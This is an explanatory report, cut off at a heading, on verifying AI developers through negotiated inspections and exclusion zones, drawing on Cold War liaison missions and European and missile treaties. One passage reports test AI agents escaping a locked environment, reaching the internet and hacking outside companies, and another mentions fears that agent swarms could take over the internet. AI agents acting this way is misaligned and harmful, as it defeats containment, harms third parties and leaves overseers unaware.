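# Negotiated observer access and exclusion zones as a model for verifying AI developers

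## What are negotiated access and exclusion zones, and why might AI rivals want them?

Negotiated access means that a state or company admits outside observers on terms it has agreed to in advance. Rivals usually admit each other's observers, and each side keeps something closed. The closed part is called an exclusion zone, or a "restricted area" in older military usage. Rival powers have made such agreements since 1946, when the Soviet Union and its wartime allies began exchanging military liaison missions in occupied Germany.

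The visitor signs to learn things that satellites and intercepted signals can't supply, and the host signs to be believed. A government that isn't preparing an attack can't easily prove it by saying so, because a government that was preparing one would say the same thing. Letting a sceptical foreign officer drive past the barracks is more convincing, because it carries little risk for an honest host but could expose a dishonest one.

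Few developers will open everything to a rival, so without exclusion zones there would usually be no agreement. A developer that cheats will put the prohibited work inside its zone, so the parties negotiate how large the zone may be, how long it may last, and whether anyone may watch its edges. Reciprocity sustains the arrangement, because each side grants comparable access and can withdraw it if the other breaches the agreement.

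An exclusion can apply to a place, a period or a subject:

- Place: commanders in Cold War Germany marked off garrisons that the other side's liaison officers could not enter.
- Period: the same commanders closed further stretches of country for the length of a manoeuvre.
- Subject: under New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty of 2010, hosts could drape covers over warheads, so that inspectors counted them without seeing their design.

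An agreement with an AI company might close a research floor to observers, bar visits in the weeks before a product release, and put the company's training methods off limits.

### Reassuring a rival and checking a promise

Confidence-building means showing a rival that nothing alarming is under way. For example, an army might invite foreign officers to watch its tanks practise river crossings during an autumn exercise, making rumours of an invasion somewhat less credible. The officers do not give a pass or fail judgement. Verification means checking a specific promise, such as a limit on the number of missiles at a named base. Visitors count the missiles, compare the total with what the host declared, and report whether they match.

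An exclusion zone can do more harm to verification than to confidence-building. Confidence-building can rely on observers, who watch whatever is in front of them and may still form a fair impression if a tenth of the countryside is closed to them. Verification needs inspectors, who arrive with a specific question and the right to go wherever they need to answer it. If that question concerns the closed tenth, they can't answer it by inspecting the rest.

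Treaty negotiators partly solve this problem with managed access. Before the inspector enters the sensitive site, the host takes protective steps, such as covering equipment, that still let the inspector answer the compliance question. Anything else the inspector learns is collateral information, which hosts often worry about more than the answer.

Verification also requires a promise specific enough to check. In November 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that involve AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so an inspector would not know which sites to visit.

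### What there is to see at an AI developer, and why it is secret

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts or acts well. This takes weeks or months on AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings with heavy power and cooling supplies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

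Chips are useful evidence because they put a ceiling on what anybody could have trained at a site. The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^26 operations if it ran them at 40% of that speed for 100 days. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which this site would exceed in 29 days. An inspector who can confirm the chip count and running time therefore has some evidence of whether a developer kept a promise to stay below a computing limit.

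A rival could use the same figures. A foreign military could use chip counts and locations to judge how strong the other side is and which buildings to sabotage. A competitor could judge how good a company's engineering is from the share of top speed its chips achieve. Even the total training compute is sensitive, because if a company matches its competitors' results with a third of their compute, they can infer from the total that it has a technique worth stealing.

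Much of this is visible from outside. States check treaties with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. A satellite can pick out a large data centre by its power lines and cooling plant. But it can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, which is the main reason to want people or instruments inside.

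Weights are the hardest case. They are very good evidence, since an assessor who can run the model can test what it is able to do. But they are also the entire product, so anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Arms control has dealt with secrets for decades, but mostly with secrets that a visitor would still need a factory to exploit, such as the design of a missile.

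### Who would be looking at whom

The relation between two states, in practice the United States and China, most closely resembles the historical cases. Each has laboratories that it can open to observers and close again if the other cheats.

Two competing companies also have comparable things to show each other. But a competitor's engineers are among the riskiest visitors a company could admit, and competition law is an obstacle to rivals agreeing to slow down. An outside assessor has no laboratory to open in return, so access is not reciprocal, and the assessor's main leverage is the ability to walk away and say why.

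In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan whose steps roughly follow these pairings, starting with the assessor. The first step is for each leading company to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and had begun by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this are "legally challenging" and need government support. The third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

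Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. That seems right for promises that companies make to their own public or government, but it is less clear for the third step. An assessor whom Washington trusts would not satisfy Beijing, which would want to send its own people or agree on somebody neutral.

American companies have already accepted outside assessment in principle. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements,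 though Trump called it morally binding.

### Why the question is live

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. People usually argue for outside inspection on the ground that a developer might lie, but this incident shows that a developer can also be unaware for days of what its own AI agents have done.

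A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version listed 1,171 names, Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Willison also noted the name of Ilya Sutskever, of the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

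The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Their one request is that the US government "support an international effort" to produce "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of this automated development, where "pace" means slow down. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not name the tools. Inspection is an obvious candidate, because the signatories cite competitive pressure as the reason no company or country slows down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

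That pressure also underlies the standard objection to slowing down, which is that one side can't do it without seeing what the other does. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, both between laboratories and between countries. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. American laboratories and officials particularly fear losing the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are closing the gap.

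An example with invented numbers shows what observation changes. A month in which both sides slow down is worth 3 to each, and a month in which both race is worth 1 to each. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Neither side can see what the other is doing. Each side then does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each.

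Now let each side slow for as long as it sees the other slowing, and let cheating come to light after k months. The cheat collects 4 a month for k months and 1 a month from then on. If a side values each month at a fraction d of the month before, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

d^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

Detection within ten months is fast enough when d is 0.9, but it has to come within three months when d is 0.7, a value that better fits someone who thinks the next few months will decide the race.

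So the objection is a good argument against slowing down without knowing whether rivals are doing the same, and therefore for inspection. But the calculation makes inspection look better than it is, because it assumes that the honest side can catch up immediately once it detects cheating. If a few months of secret racing gave a lasting lead, the honest side would also need a long enough response window, the time between detecting a breach and when it is too late to respond. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. If that is even roughly right, a yearly inspection would be of little use.

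It is unclear whether both governments want such a bargain. China has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a Chinese official could fairly ask why China should help preserve that lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the United States ahead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

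As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known agreement between AI powers to inspect each other's laboratories or data centres. The United States and China do have a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), and a plan to share testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Under all of these arrangements, each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it.

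## How did the Cold War liaison missions in Germany work?

From 1946 to 1990, American, British and French officers drove around East Germany in uniform, observing the Soviet army. Soviet officers did the same with Western forces in West Germany. Their units, the military liaison missions, are the closest precedent for AI rivals admitting each other's observers. Each host closed part of its territory to the missions, and the arrangement survived the building of the Berlin Wall, repeated shootings and the deaths of two observers in the 1980s.

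The missions were a form of confidence-building. Their officers reported what they saw but, unlike treaty inspectors in Europe after 1986, had no agreed limit on Soviet tanks to check.

### What the agreements allowed

In November 1944 the wartime Allies agreed that each commander-in-chief in occupied Germany would receive military representatives from the other zones. In February 1946 General Robertson for Britain and Marshal Zhukov for the Soviet Union agreed in principle to exchange whole missions, according to the minutes of a British intelligence committee held by History Commons. Their agreement took effect on 16 September 1946, according to King's Collections' *Robertson-Malinin agreement*. General Lucius Clay, of the American military government, pushed for a similar agreement, according to *Covert Legions*, a US Army history. The Americans and the French signed their own agreements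 in the spring of 1947.

| Agreement | Date | Western mission | Passes for each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robertson-Malinin | September 1946 | British | 31 |
| Huebner-Malinin | April 1947 | American | 14 |
| Noiret-Malinin | April 1947 | French | 18 |

The West could have 63 people touring East Germany at a time, and the Soviet Union could have the same number touring West Germany.

The American agreement, reproduced in the CIA's *Letter to General Bruce C. Clarke, From (Sanitized)* (1962), has 17 short clauses. It gave members of each mission permanent passes for "complete freedom of travel" on the other side's territory, "without escort or supervision", except in "places of disposition of military units". Members had to apply to visit a headquarters, a unit, a military school or a factory under the host's control, and the host had to act on the request within 24 to 72 hours.

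The agreement gave the mission's buildings full extraterritorial status and its couriers the immunity of diplomatic couriers, but it had no similar clause for officers on the road. Their protection developed through custom, and by the 1960s Soviet commanders were describing it as diplomatic immunity. Soldiers who stopped a mission car could not search it, according to the New York Times report *Slain U.S. Major Had One Exploit* (Markham, 1985).

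The missions' stated purpose was liaison between the two commanders and their staffs. Each mission could also look after its own citizens and their property in the other zone. Historians usually describe a shift from liaison to spying as relations worsened, as *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions* (Stewart, 2022) does for the Americans. This shift was smaller for the British. In 1946, when British officials expected a mission of at least ten, the intelligence committee suggested including four fairly senior intelligence officers in that number, according to another of its minutes at History Commons.

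The Soviets also spied on the American mission they hosted. They gave it a mansion in Potsdam, just outside Berlin, and American counter-intelligence soon uncovered an attempt to place a Soviet spy among the German maintenance staff. The Americans assumed that the Soviets were listening to every telephone call. *Covert Legions* describes how the Americans kept the house mainly for ceremonies and official messages, and lodged most of their people and did their classified work in Berlin.

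### How a tour ran

The missions called a patrol a "tour". An American tour consisted of an officer who spoke Russian and a non-commissioned officer who spoke German and drove their four-wheel-drive car. A British tour had three people. Both crews wore uniform, drove marked cars and carried no weapons.

According to the U.S. Army, American tours carried binoculars, night-vision goggles, cameras, tape recorders, maps and rations, but never "espionage gear". Markham, however, described the cars as typically full of sophisticated listening devices. The Army's account is an official tribute to the mission, so its denial deserves some caution.

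Intelligence agencies at home chose many of the targets. A tour might watch a garrison, a gunnery range, a river crossing or a railway siding where tanks were being loaded. New or modified equipment was the highest priority. About 50 Americans without passes supported the 14 who had them by identifying equipment and analysing what the tours brought back.

In an essay for Centrum Balticum, Bernd von Kostka, a curator at the Allied Museum in Berlin, wrote that the three Western missions divided East Germany into three areas, one for each mission, and swapped every few weeks. They spoke by telephone almost daily and met once a week to avoid duplication. In some years their members took more than 500,000 photographs.

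Both sides knew the missions were spying. Dave Butler, a British veteran, told Forces News, "We were spying. They knew it and we knew they knew it." The Soviet missions in West Germany worked similarly, and Western diplomats told Markham that Soviet liaison troops had been caught climbing the fences of NATO bases. Much less is public about the Soviet missions than about the Western ones.

### Restricted areas, permanent and temporary

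The exception for "places of disposition of military units" plainly covered a barracks, but it was less clear whether it covered a wood where a tank company had camped for the night, or a firing range that was not in use. The Soviet command settled many of these questions by declaring restricted areas and notifying the missions. Permanent restricted areas covered about a quarter of East Germany, and temporary ones closed further stretches, for instance during manoeuvres. Together they usually covered 25 to 33 per cent of the country, according to von Kostka, or roughly the area of Belgium.

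According to Britain's Military Intelligence Museum, the British agreement allowed for restricted areas from the beginning, but the Soviets imposed more of them and increased their harassment as the missions turned to intelligence work. Observers who look for more than the host agreed to can expect the host to expand the exclusion zones.

The Western side also had closed areas, and one of its earliest exclusions covered laboratories. In 1946 the British were restricting Soviet visits to research establishments in their zone, and officials recommended lifting the restrictions only once all research there had stopped, according to minutes at History Commons. By the 1980s both the Soviet and NATO commands were declaring areas off limits, as Markham reported.

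Unofficial signs forbidding the missions to enter also stood around most military sites in East Germany, many of them outside any restricted area that the Soviets had declared. British tours ignored the prohibition and used the signs to find sites worth observing. Some crews took signs as souvenirs, or so that they could claim never to have seen one.

Temporary restricted areas also gave away information. To keep the missions out of a district for a week, the Soviet command had to tell them which district and when, and Western officers asked why. A host could avoid this only by closing areas permanently, or so often that a closure no longer indicated anything unusual.

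### Detentions, rammings and the crisis of 1962

The Americans called being caught "getting clobbered". A 1983 internal memorandum, quoted in Thompson's *Getting Clobbered*, gives an average of 10 to 15 detentions or incidents a year from more than 600 American tours, or about 2 per cent of tours. The mission considered two or three of these incidents a year serious.

Most detentions were a nuisance. Western crews did not recognise the authority of the East German police or army, so they sat in the car and waited for a Soviet officer. Others were dangerous, with Soviet and East German drivers side-swiping mission cars, ramming them or reversing trucks into them. On 13 March 1979 one American car rolled over twice, and the officer inside could not work for four weeks. In 1973 a bullet went through an American driver's boot and barely missed his foot. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police,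 also followed the tours.

The best record of how the two sides handled a serious breach dates from the spring of 1962. East German police had badly wounded a member of the British mission and fired on an American car near Gotha. The Americans put guards around the Soviet mission in Frankfurt, and Marshal Ivan Koniev, the Soviet commander, responded by putting guards around the American house in Potsdam. On 5 April Koniev met the American commander, General Bruce Clarke, in Potsdam. The CIA file contains an account of their conversation based on American notes.

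Clarke counted about 60 incidents involving the American mission in two and a half years, five or six of them with shots fired, and 20 involving the Soviet mission, none with shots fired. Koniev replied that he had known only of the latest. He produced his own list of American violations, but did not want to discuss either list. Clarke wanted rules under which local police would have no power over mission members except in serious cases, and would report any offence to the Soviet headquarters, which could pass it to the American commander. Koniev seemed to agree to the reporting of minor offences, though both men were talking at once, so it is not certain that he did. He would not add anything to the 1947 text, and he insisted that East German police were subject to East German law. The American and Soviet navies later wrote rules like those Clarke wanted, to cover incidents at sea.

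One of Clarke's generals asked whether this meant the Soviets would not shoot. Koniev said the Soviets had already expressed regret about the shooting and considered the matter closed. The two commanders then approved a short communiqué stating that the missions would resume normal operations by 12:01 a.m. under the 1947 agreement. Soviet soldiers in Potsdam cleared their barrier within ten minutes, and the Americans promised to withdraw their guards in Frankfurt within half an hour.

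Clarke crossed into Potsdam at 1.50 that afternoon and left shortly before eight. The talks were quick because they left out everything contentious, including who was at fault. The observers could go back on the road, but the question of when a guard might fire remained open.

### The deaths of Mariotti and Nicholson

On 22 March 1984, a heavy East German military truck hit a French mission car head-on near Halle, killing Philippe Mariotti, who was in the car. Markham reported that some members of the missions regarded this as a thinly disguised homicide. After French commanders complained, the Soviet military reportedly promised to prevent anything similar.

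About a year later, on 24 March 1985, a Soviet sentry near Ludwigslust shot Major Arthur Nicholson of the American mission while Nicholson was photographing a tank shed through a window. Nicholson had once got inside a Soviet tank to take photographs, but this was a routine trip. Teams had visited the range many times, and the head of the mission, Colonel Roland Lajoie, said in Military Times' *Officer remembered 30 years after Cold War killing* (2015) that it "should have been a milk run".

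The sentry had first fired towards the car, where Nicholson's driver, Sergeant Jessie Schatz, was waiting. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the sentry gave no verbal warning, and Soviet soldiers stopped Schatz from giving first aid and left Nicholson without medical help for about an hour. That evening a Soviet general demanded the car, the body and the right to interrogate Schatz. Lajoie refused, and the general gave way after more than two hours of negotiation (*The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army Major*, 2026). The crew and the car thus kept their customary immunity even after the shooting.

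The two governments disagreed about where Nicholson had been. *American Officer Killed by Russian in East Germany*, in the New York Times, quoted Vladimir Kulagin, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, as saying that Nicholson had been caught "red-handed" in a restricted area. The Soviet news agency Tass gave the same location, according to NPR's *Death of Major Nicholson* (1985). American officials said he had been 300 to 500 yards outside the restricted area, on ground that had been restricted until the month before.

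The American version seems more likely to be right about the boundary, since it includes the awkward detail that the line had just moved. A sentry who had learned the old boundary could have made an honest mistake, though nobody has shown that this one did. An unnamed Western intelligence source suggested to Markham that the sentry was away from his post in the woods and panicked. Even outside the restricted area, Nicholson may not have had a right to be there, because a shed full of tanks might still count as a place of disposition of military units under the 1947 text. The White House answered that officers on both sides had worked this way for decades, which is a claim about custom more than about wording.

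The settlement took three years:

- At the end of March 1985 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, agreed that the army commanders should meet, as NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks* reported.
- On 12 April Generals Glenn Otis and Mikhail Zaitsev met in Potsdam. Otis asked for an apology and for compensation for the family, and Zaitsev referred both requests to higher authority.
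- On 16 April the State Department announced that Zaitsev had promised that Soviet troops would not use force or weapons against the missions.
- On 18 April Dobrynin described the order as a ban on shooting mission members in restricted areas. A Soviet embassy official then clarified that it applied to the whole of East Germany, according to Shultz, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*.
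- On 22 April the Soviet embassy declared that its forces kept the right to use force against "unknown intruders". The White House called the statement unacceptable.
- In 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, "I'm sorry that this occurred", according to Human Rights Columbia's *Political Apologies*.

The pledge was weaker than it looked, because a sentry could call almost anyone an unknown intruder. Violence continued after the settlement, but the Soviets became quicker to admit responsibility. In July 1985 a Soviet truck rammed Lajoie's car, and Soviet officers accepted that their soldiers were "completely at fault", although they denied that it was deliberate. A White House official wrote that old hands could not recall the Soviets ever being so forthcoming, according to Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive.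 Thompson notes that the Soviets apologised outright after another shooting injured an American driver in September 1987.

### Did the missions give warning, or reassurance?

The missions' best-supported achievements concern equipment. Stewart, a US Army historian, credits the American mission with being the first to identify the PT-76 light tank, the SS-21 missile and the T-80 tank. The mission also published a yearly list of Soviet units in Germany, and papers collected on its tours suggested that Soviet troops were much less ready for war than American analysts had thought. Andrew Long's 2024 history of the British mission describes a similar success with an air-defence missile that nobody in the West had seen in Germany before. Alexander (2026), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, reviewed Long's book in *BRIXMIS and the Secret Cold War* and found its case for the mission's value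 credible.

The claim that the missions would have given warning of an attack is harder to test, because no attack came. Lajoie wrote that eight or more Allied tours were out "on every single day throughout the Cold War", all looking for signs of imminent hostilities. Von Kostka describes six teams, three on the ground and three watching aircraft, that together covered most of the country, but the exact number matters less than their constant presence.

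Suppose, for illustration, that each tour has a 10 per cent chance per day of noticing an army's preparations to attack. Six tours a day make 42 attempts in a week, and the chance that they all miss is 0.9^42, or about 1 per cent. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the army can make all its preparations inside restricted areas, every tour misses for the same reason, and sending more tours doesn't help.

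An army in East Germany could not hide indefinitely, because its tanks had to move onto roads, railways and bridges before an invasion. That is probably why the missions could tolerate the closure of a third of the country. An AI developer that already has its chips and power supply in place, however, can train a model for months without moving anything visible out of the building, so an exclusion zone of the same size could hide much more.

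Stewart also calls the missions unwitting "confidence building measures" that gave each side some comfort that the other was not about to start a war. Von Kostka similarly says that mission members learned what a potential enemy was not up to. Both claims are plausible, but neither writer cites a dated crisis in which a tour's report changed a government's decision. Ofner (2024) is more sceptical in *Uniform Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on the American mission. Ofner argues that the mission's work showed a constant gap between American public fears and what the Soviets were willing and able to do, and that Washington underused the reports because they were not politically useful. If so, the observers often had reassuring news, but their own government had little interest in it.

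Little is known about whether the Soviet missions reassured Moscow. Alexander criticises Long for making little use of East German and Soviet archives, and most published work on the missions has the same gap.

### Why neither side closed them

The explanation with the most direct evidence for why the missions lasted is that each side could retaliate against the other's mission. In 1962 each commander had the other's mission under guard within days, and both lifted the guards on the same evening. If the Americans had expelled the Soviet mission after Nicholson's death, they would very probably have lost their own, and with it their view of the Soviet army just when they trusted it least. Yet the threat of retaliation protected the missions much better than it protected the people in them. By Clarke's count, the Americans suffered three times as many incidents as the Soviets, and they did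 not respond by shooting at Soviet officers.

The missions must have worked partly because both sides valued them, since a threat to close the other side's mission is only effective if that side wants to keep it. Their value to the West is well documented. The main evidence that the Soviet Union valued its missions is that it kept three in West Germany for over four decades and continued to accept Western missions in exchange.

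The missions' small size helped them survive. The Western side had 63 passes, against several hundred thousand Soviet troops in East Germany, so a host could follow many of the tours and limit what their members saw. But a few people can still do damage, as Nicholson's visit to the tank showed, so small numbers alone would probably not have saved the missions.

The commanders' authority explains why access was restored quickly better than it explains why the missions survived. Clarke and Koniev could restore access in an afternoon because they commanded the guards. But during a break in the talks, Koniev's staff contacted somebody, possibly the Soviet ambassador, before Koniev accepted a joint statement. In 1985 the generals could discuss orders to sentries, but Zaitsev had no authority to apologize, and the dispute went up to Shultz and Dobrynin.

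The agreements may also have lasted simply because it was easier for both sides to keep using the old text. They rested on the Allies' rights as occupiers, and nobody could rewrite them without reopening the question of who governed Germany. In 1962 Koniev asked to see the original agreement of 1947 and praised it as well written. Later in the same meeting he told Clarke that there was no Soviet occupation zone, but still proposed that the missions continue under that agreement. The missions ended on 2 October 1990, the day before Germany reunified.

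East Germany had not signed the agreements and had no mission of its own in the West. It gained "no advantage whatsoever" from them, in von Kostka's words, and resented the missions. It could not stop the tours, so the Stasi made the missions' work as difficult as possible. An East German truck killed Mariotti, and East German police fired the shots that led to the meeting of 1962. The threat of losing access could restrain Moscow but not East Germany, which had none. This does not fully explain the violence, since a Soviet sentry shot Nicholson. Still, if two AI powers agreed to inspect data centres in a third country, they would need that country's consent and would probably have to offer it something in return.

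## How did European and missile treaties limit what inspectors could see?

The liaison officers in Germany worked within limits that Soviet commanders announced and sentries enforced. Between 1986 and 1992, the two blocs wrote both access and its limits into agreements covering most of Europe. Some closed particular places to inspectors. One let inspectors check what came out of a factory but not go inside, and another allowed flights over whole countries but restricted the aircraft's cameras. Roland Lajoie, who headed the American mission in Potsdam when a Soviet sentry shot Major Nicholson, later ran the US agency that carried out the missile inspections.

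### Why earlier treaties did without inspectors

Baker, Hart and Doherty found in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* that most American arms control proposals after 1945 included some form of inspection. Very few of the final treaties did, because inspection was so intrusive. From the 1960s, satellites let both sides manage without it.

Relying on satellites affected what the treaties limited. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1985) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, only after the United States dropped its demand for inspectors. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on AI chips alone might have a similar effect, because it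 would reward developers for getting more out of each chip.

The official who sent Shearer's monograph to the director of the CIA in August 1985 objected to relying on inspectors, asking why anyone would seek limits that only inspectors could check when the other side was "neurotic about secrecy and deception". Over the next few years, negotiators partly met this objection by giving inspectors narrow questions to answer and letting them see little else.

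### Stockholm and Vienna: closing some places

Diplomats from 35 states spent more than two and a half years in Stockholm negotiating rules for military exercises in Europe. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) had convened the talks. The Soviet Union preferred general declarations and did not indicate that it would accept inspectors until the late summer of 1986. The talks produced the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986).

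Each state promised 42 days' written notice of any large exercise, usually one with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. For the bigger ones, it also had to invite two observers from every other state. The host planned the observers' programme, guided them around and could examine their binoculars. It did not have to show them "restricted locations, installations or defence sites".

A state that doubted whether another was keeping these rules could demand a challenge inspection, which ran to a strict timetable:

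- The requesting state gives its reasons and marks out the area it wants to see. The host may dispute the reasons, but the dispute cannot delay the inspection.
- The host must reply within 24 hours.
- A team of up to four inspectors may enter the country within 36 hours of the request, with its own maps, cameras and binoculars.
- The team can search from the ground, from the air or both, and must finish within 48 hours of reaching the area.
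- The inspecting state sends its report to every participant.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Three 48-hour visits come to six days a year, too few for random patrols to work well, but the requesting state chose the area and could use satellites and other national technical means to decide where to send its team. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, negotiators spent many hours on procedures to make sure inspectors would fly exactly where they wanted to go.

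If a state accepts only a small quota of inspections, friendly states could use it up with inspections that aren't meant to find anything. In a statement annexed to the document, the participants pledged not to use their freedom to join or leave alliances to get around the inspection system.

Inspectors could not enter "areas or sensitive points to which access is normally denied or restricted", nor defence installations, ships, military vehicles or aircraft. These exclusions were broadly worded, but the same paragraph limited them. Closed areas had to be as few and as small as possible. A host could not close ground where a large exercise might take place, except for certain installations on it, and could not use closures to prevent an inspection. These limits ruled out temporary closures like those in East Germany.

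The rules had gaps, however. If a commander called out troops without warning them, the exercise did not require 42 days' notice, and observers had to be admitted only if it lasted more than 72 hours. The commitments were also political, so breaking them would not violate a treaty.

The same states expanded the rules in a series of Vienna Documents, beginning with the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990). These kept the 42-day notice, the quota of three inspections, the 48-hour limit and the exception for sensitive points. The main addition was a yearly exchange of information about each state's forces, down to the units and their major weapons. This information was due by 15 December in the edition reproduced by the European history archive CVCE (2005). Foreign officers could then make evaluation visits to check it.

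The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* reports that numerous states tried to use the Vienna rules during Russia's military build-up near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that December. Russia invaded in February 2022. The build-up was widely known by then, so more inspections would probably have added little. Other governments could ask Russia to explain it but could not make Russia answer honestly.

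### The two-metre rule

The CFE Treaty of 1990, which limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe, made the exclusions more precise. The United States had argued for intrusive inspection, but pushed for this change when it realised how much of its own equipment inspectors might see. American forces used more than 1,500 sites in Europe, some of which housed classified programmes, according to the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

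In March 1990 the Americans proposed a test based on size. Everything the treaty limited measured at least two metres in some dimension, so inspectors had no right to enter a building through a door narrower than two metres, or to look under a cover on anything smaller. In an early form of managed access, the host could also declare a sensitive point and delay, limit or refuse access to it. But it then had to state whether any weapons limited by the treaty were inside, and if so, display them or satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

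The Americans also wanted an officer present whenever Eastern inspectors might come across American property on an ally's base. Major Richard O'Shea, the first of these officers, arrived in February 1991 and began by listing the places to protect, since no headquarters had a complete list. He found more than 1,200 but could not finish because the inspection agency had no access to information about classified programmes, according to another chapter at FAS. An AI company with secret projects spread over several data centres could have the same difficulty, because the staff who escort inspectors need to know what to keep them away from, and telling the escorts spreads the secret further.

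### Votkinsk and Magna: watching the exit

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. In the first 60 days of inspections, American teams made 114 visits and Soviet teams made 31, mostly to count missiles at declared bases. Lajoie described the treaty's limits at the time: "it's not an anytime/anywhere regime".

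A missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains, needed extra inspection measures. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railway wagons. The main differences were inside the canisters, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

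Portal monitoring, on which the American side particularly insisted according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, was a way to tell them apart without entering the factory. Up to 30 inspectors lived beside the gate and watched it day and night. The inspection protocol, also held by FAS, lays out the procedure:

1. All large shipments leave through one gate. The site can have no more than two other exits, which sensors monitor, and inspectors may patrol the perimeter.
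2. The host declares any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reaches the gate.
3. Inspectors may weigh and measure any vehicle that comes out. If it is too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they let it go.
4. If the vehicle is big enough but the host says that it contains no missile, the host must demonstrate this.
5. If the host says that it contains a permitted missile, the inspectors may measure the canister from outside and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year they may also have a canister opened and look in.

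The inspectors could never enter the factory. Even when they opened a canister, the missile stayed inside and Soviet escorts were present.

The United States no longer made a comparable missile, so Soviet inspectors had little to monitor there. For reciprocity, the United States offered a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987 and still made other motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week. Soviet inspectors measured the large loads with a tape measure and a measuring rod and compared them with a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They also had the right to install an X-ray machine but chose not to.

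The residents were closely confined. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse with the American team, wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day in advance to go out. The Soviets often refused. The protocol allowed trips of up to 50 kilometres, for leisure only and with permission. Portal monitoring kept people on site permanently but gave them few chances to learn about things beyond what they were there to monitor.

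Each side had the right to monitor the other's plant for 13 years, until 2001. That right could have ended earlier if the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without making missiles that looked like banned ones.

### The missile canister dispute of 1990

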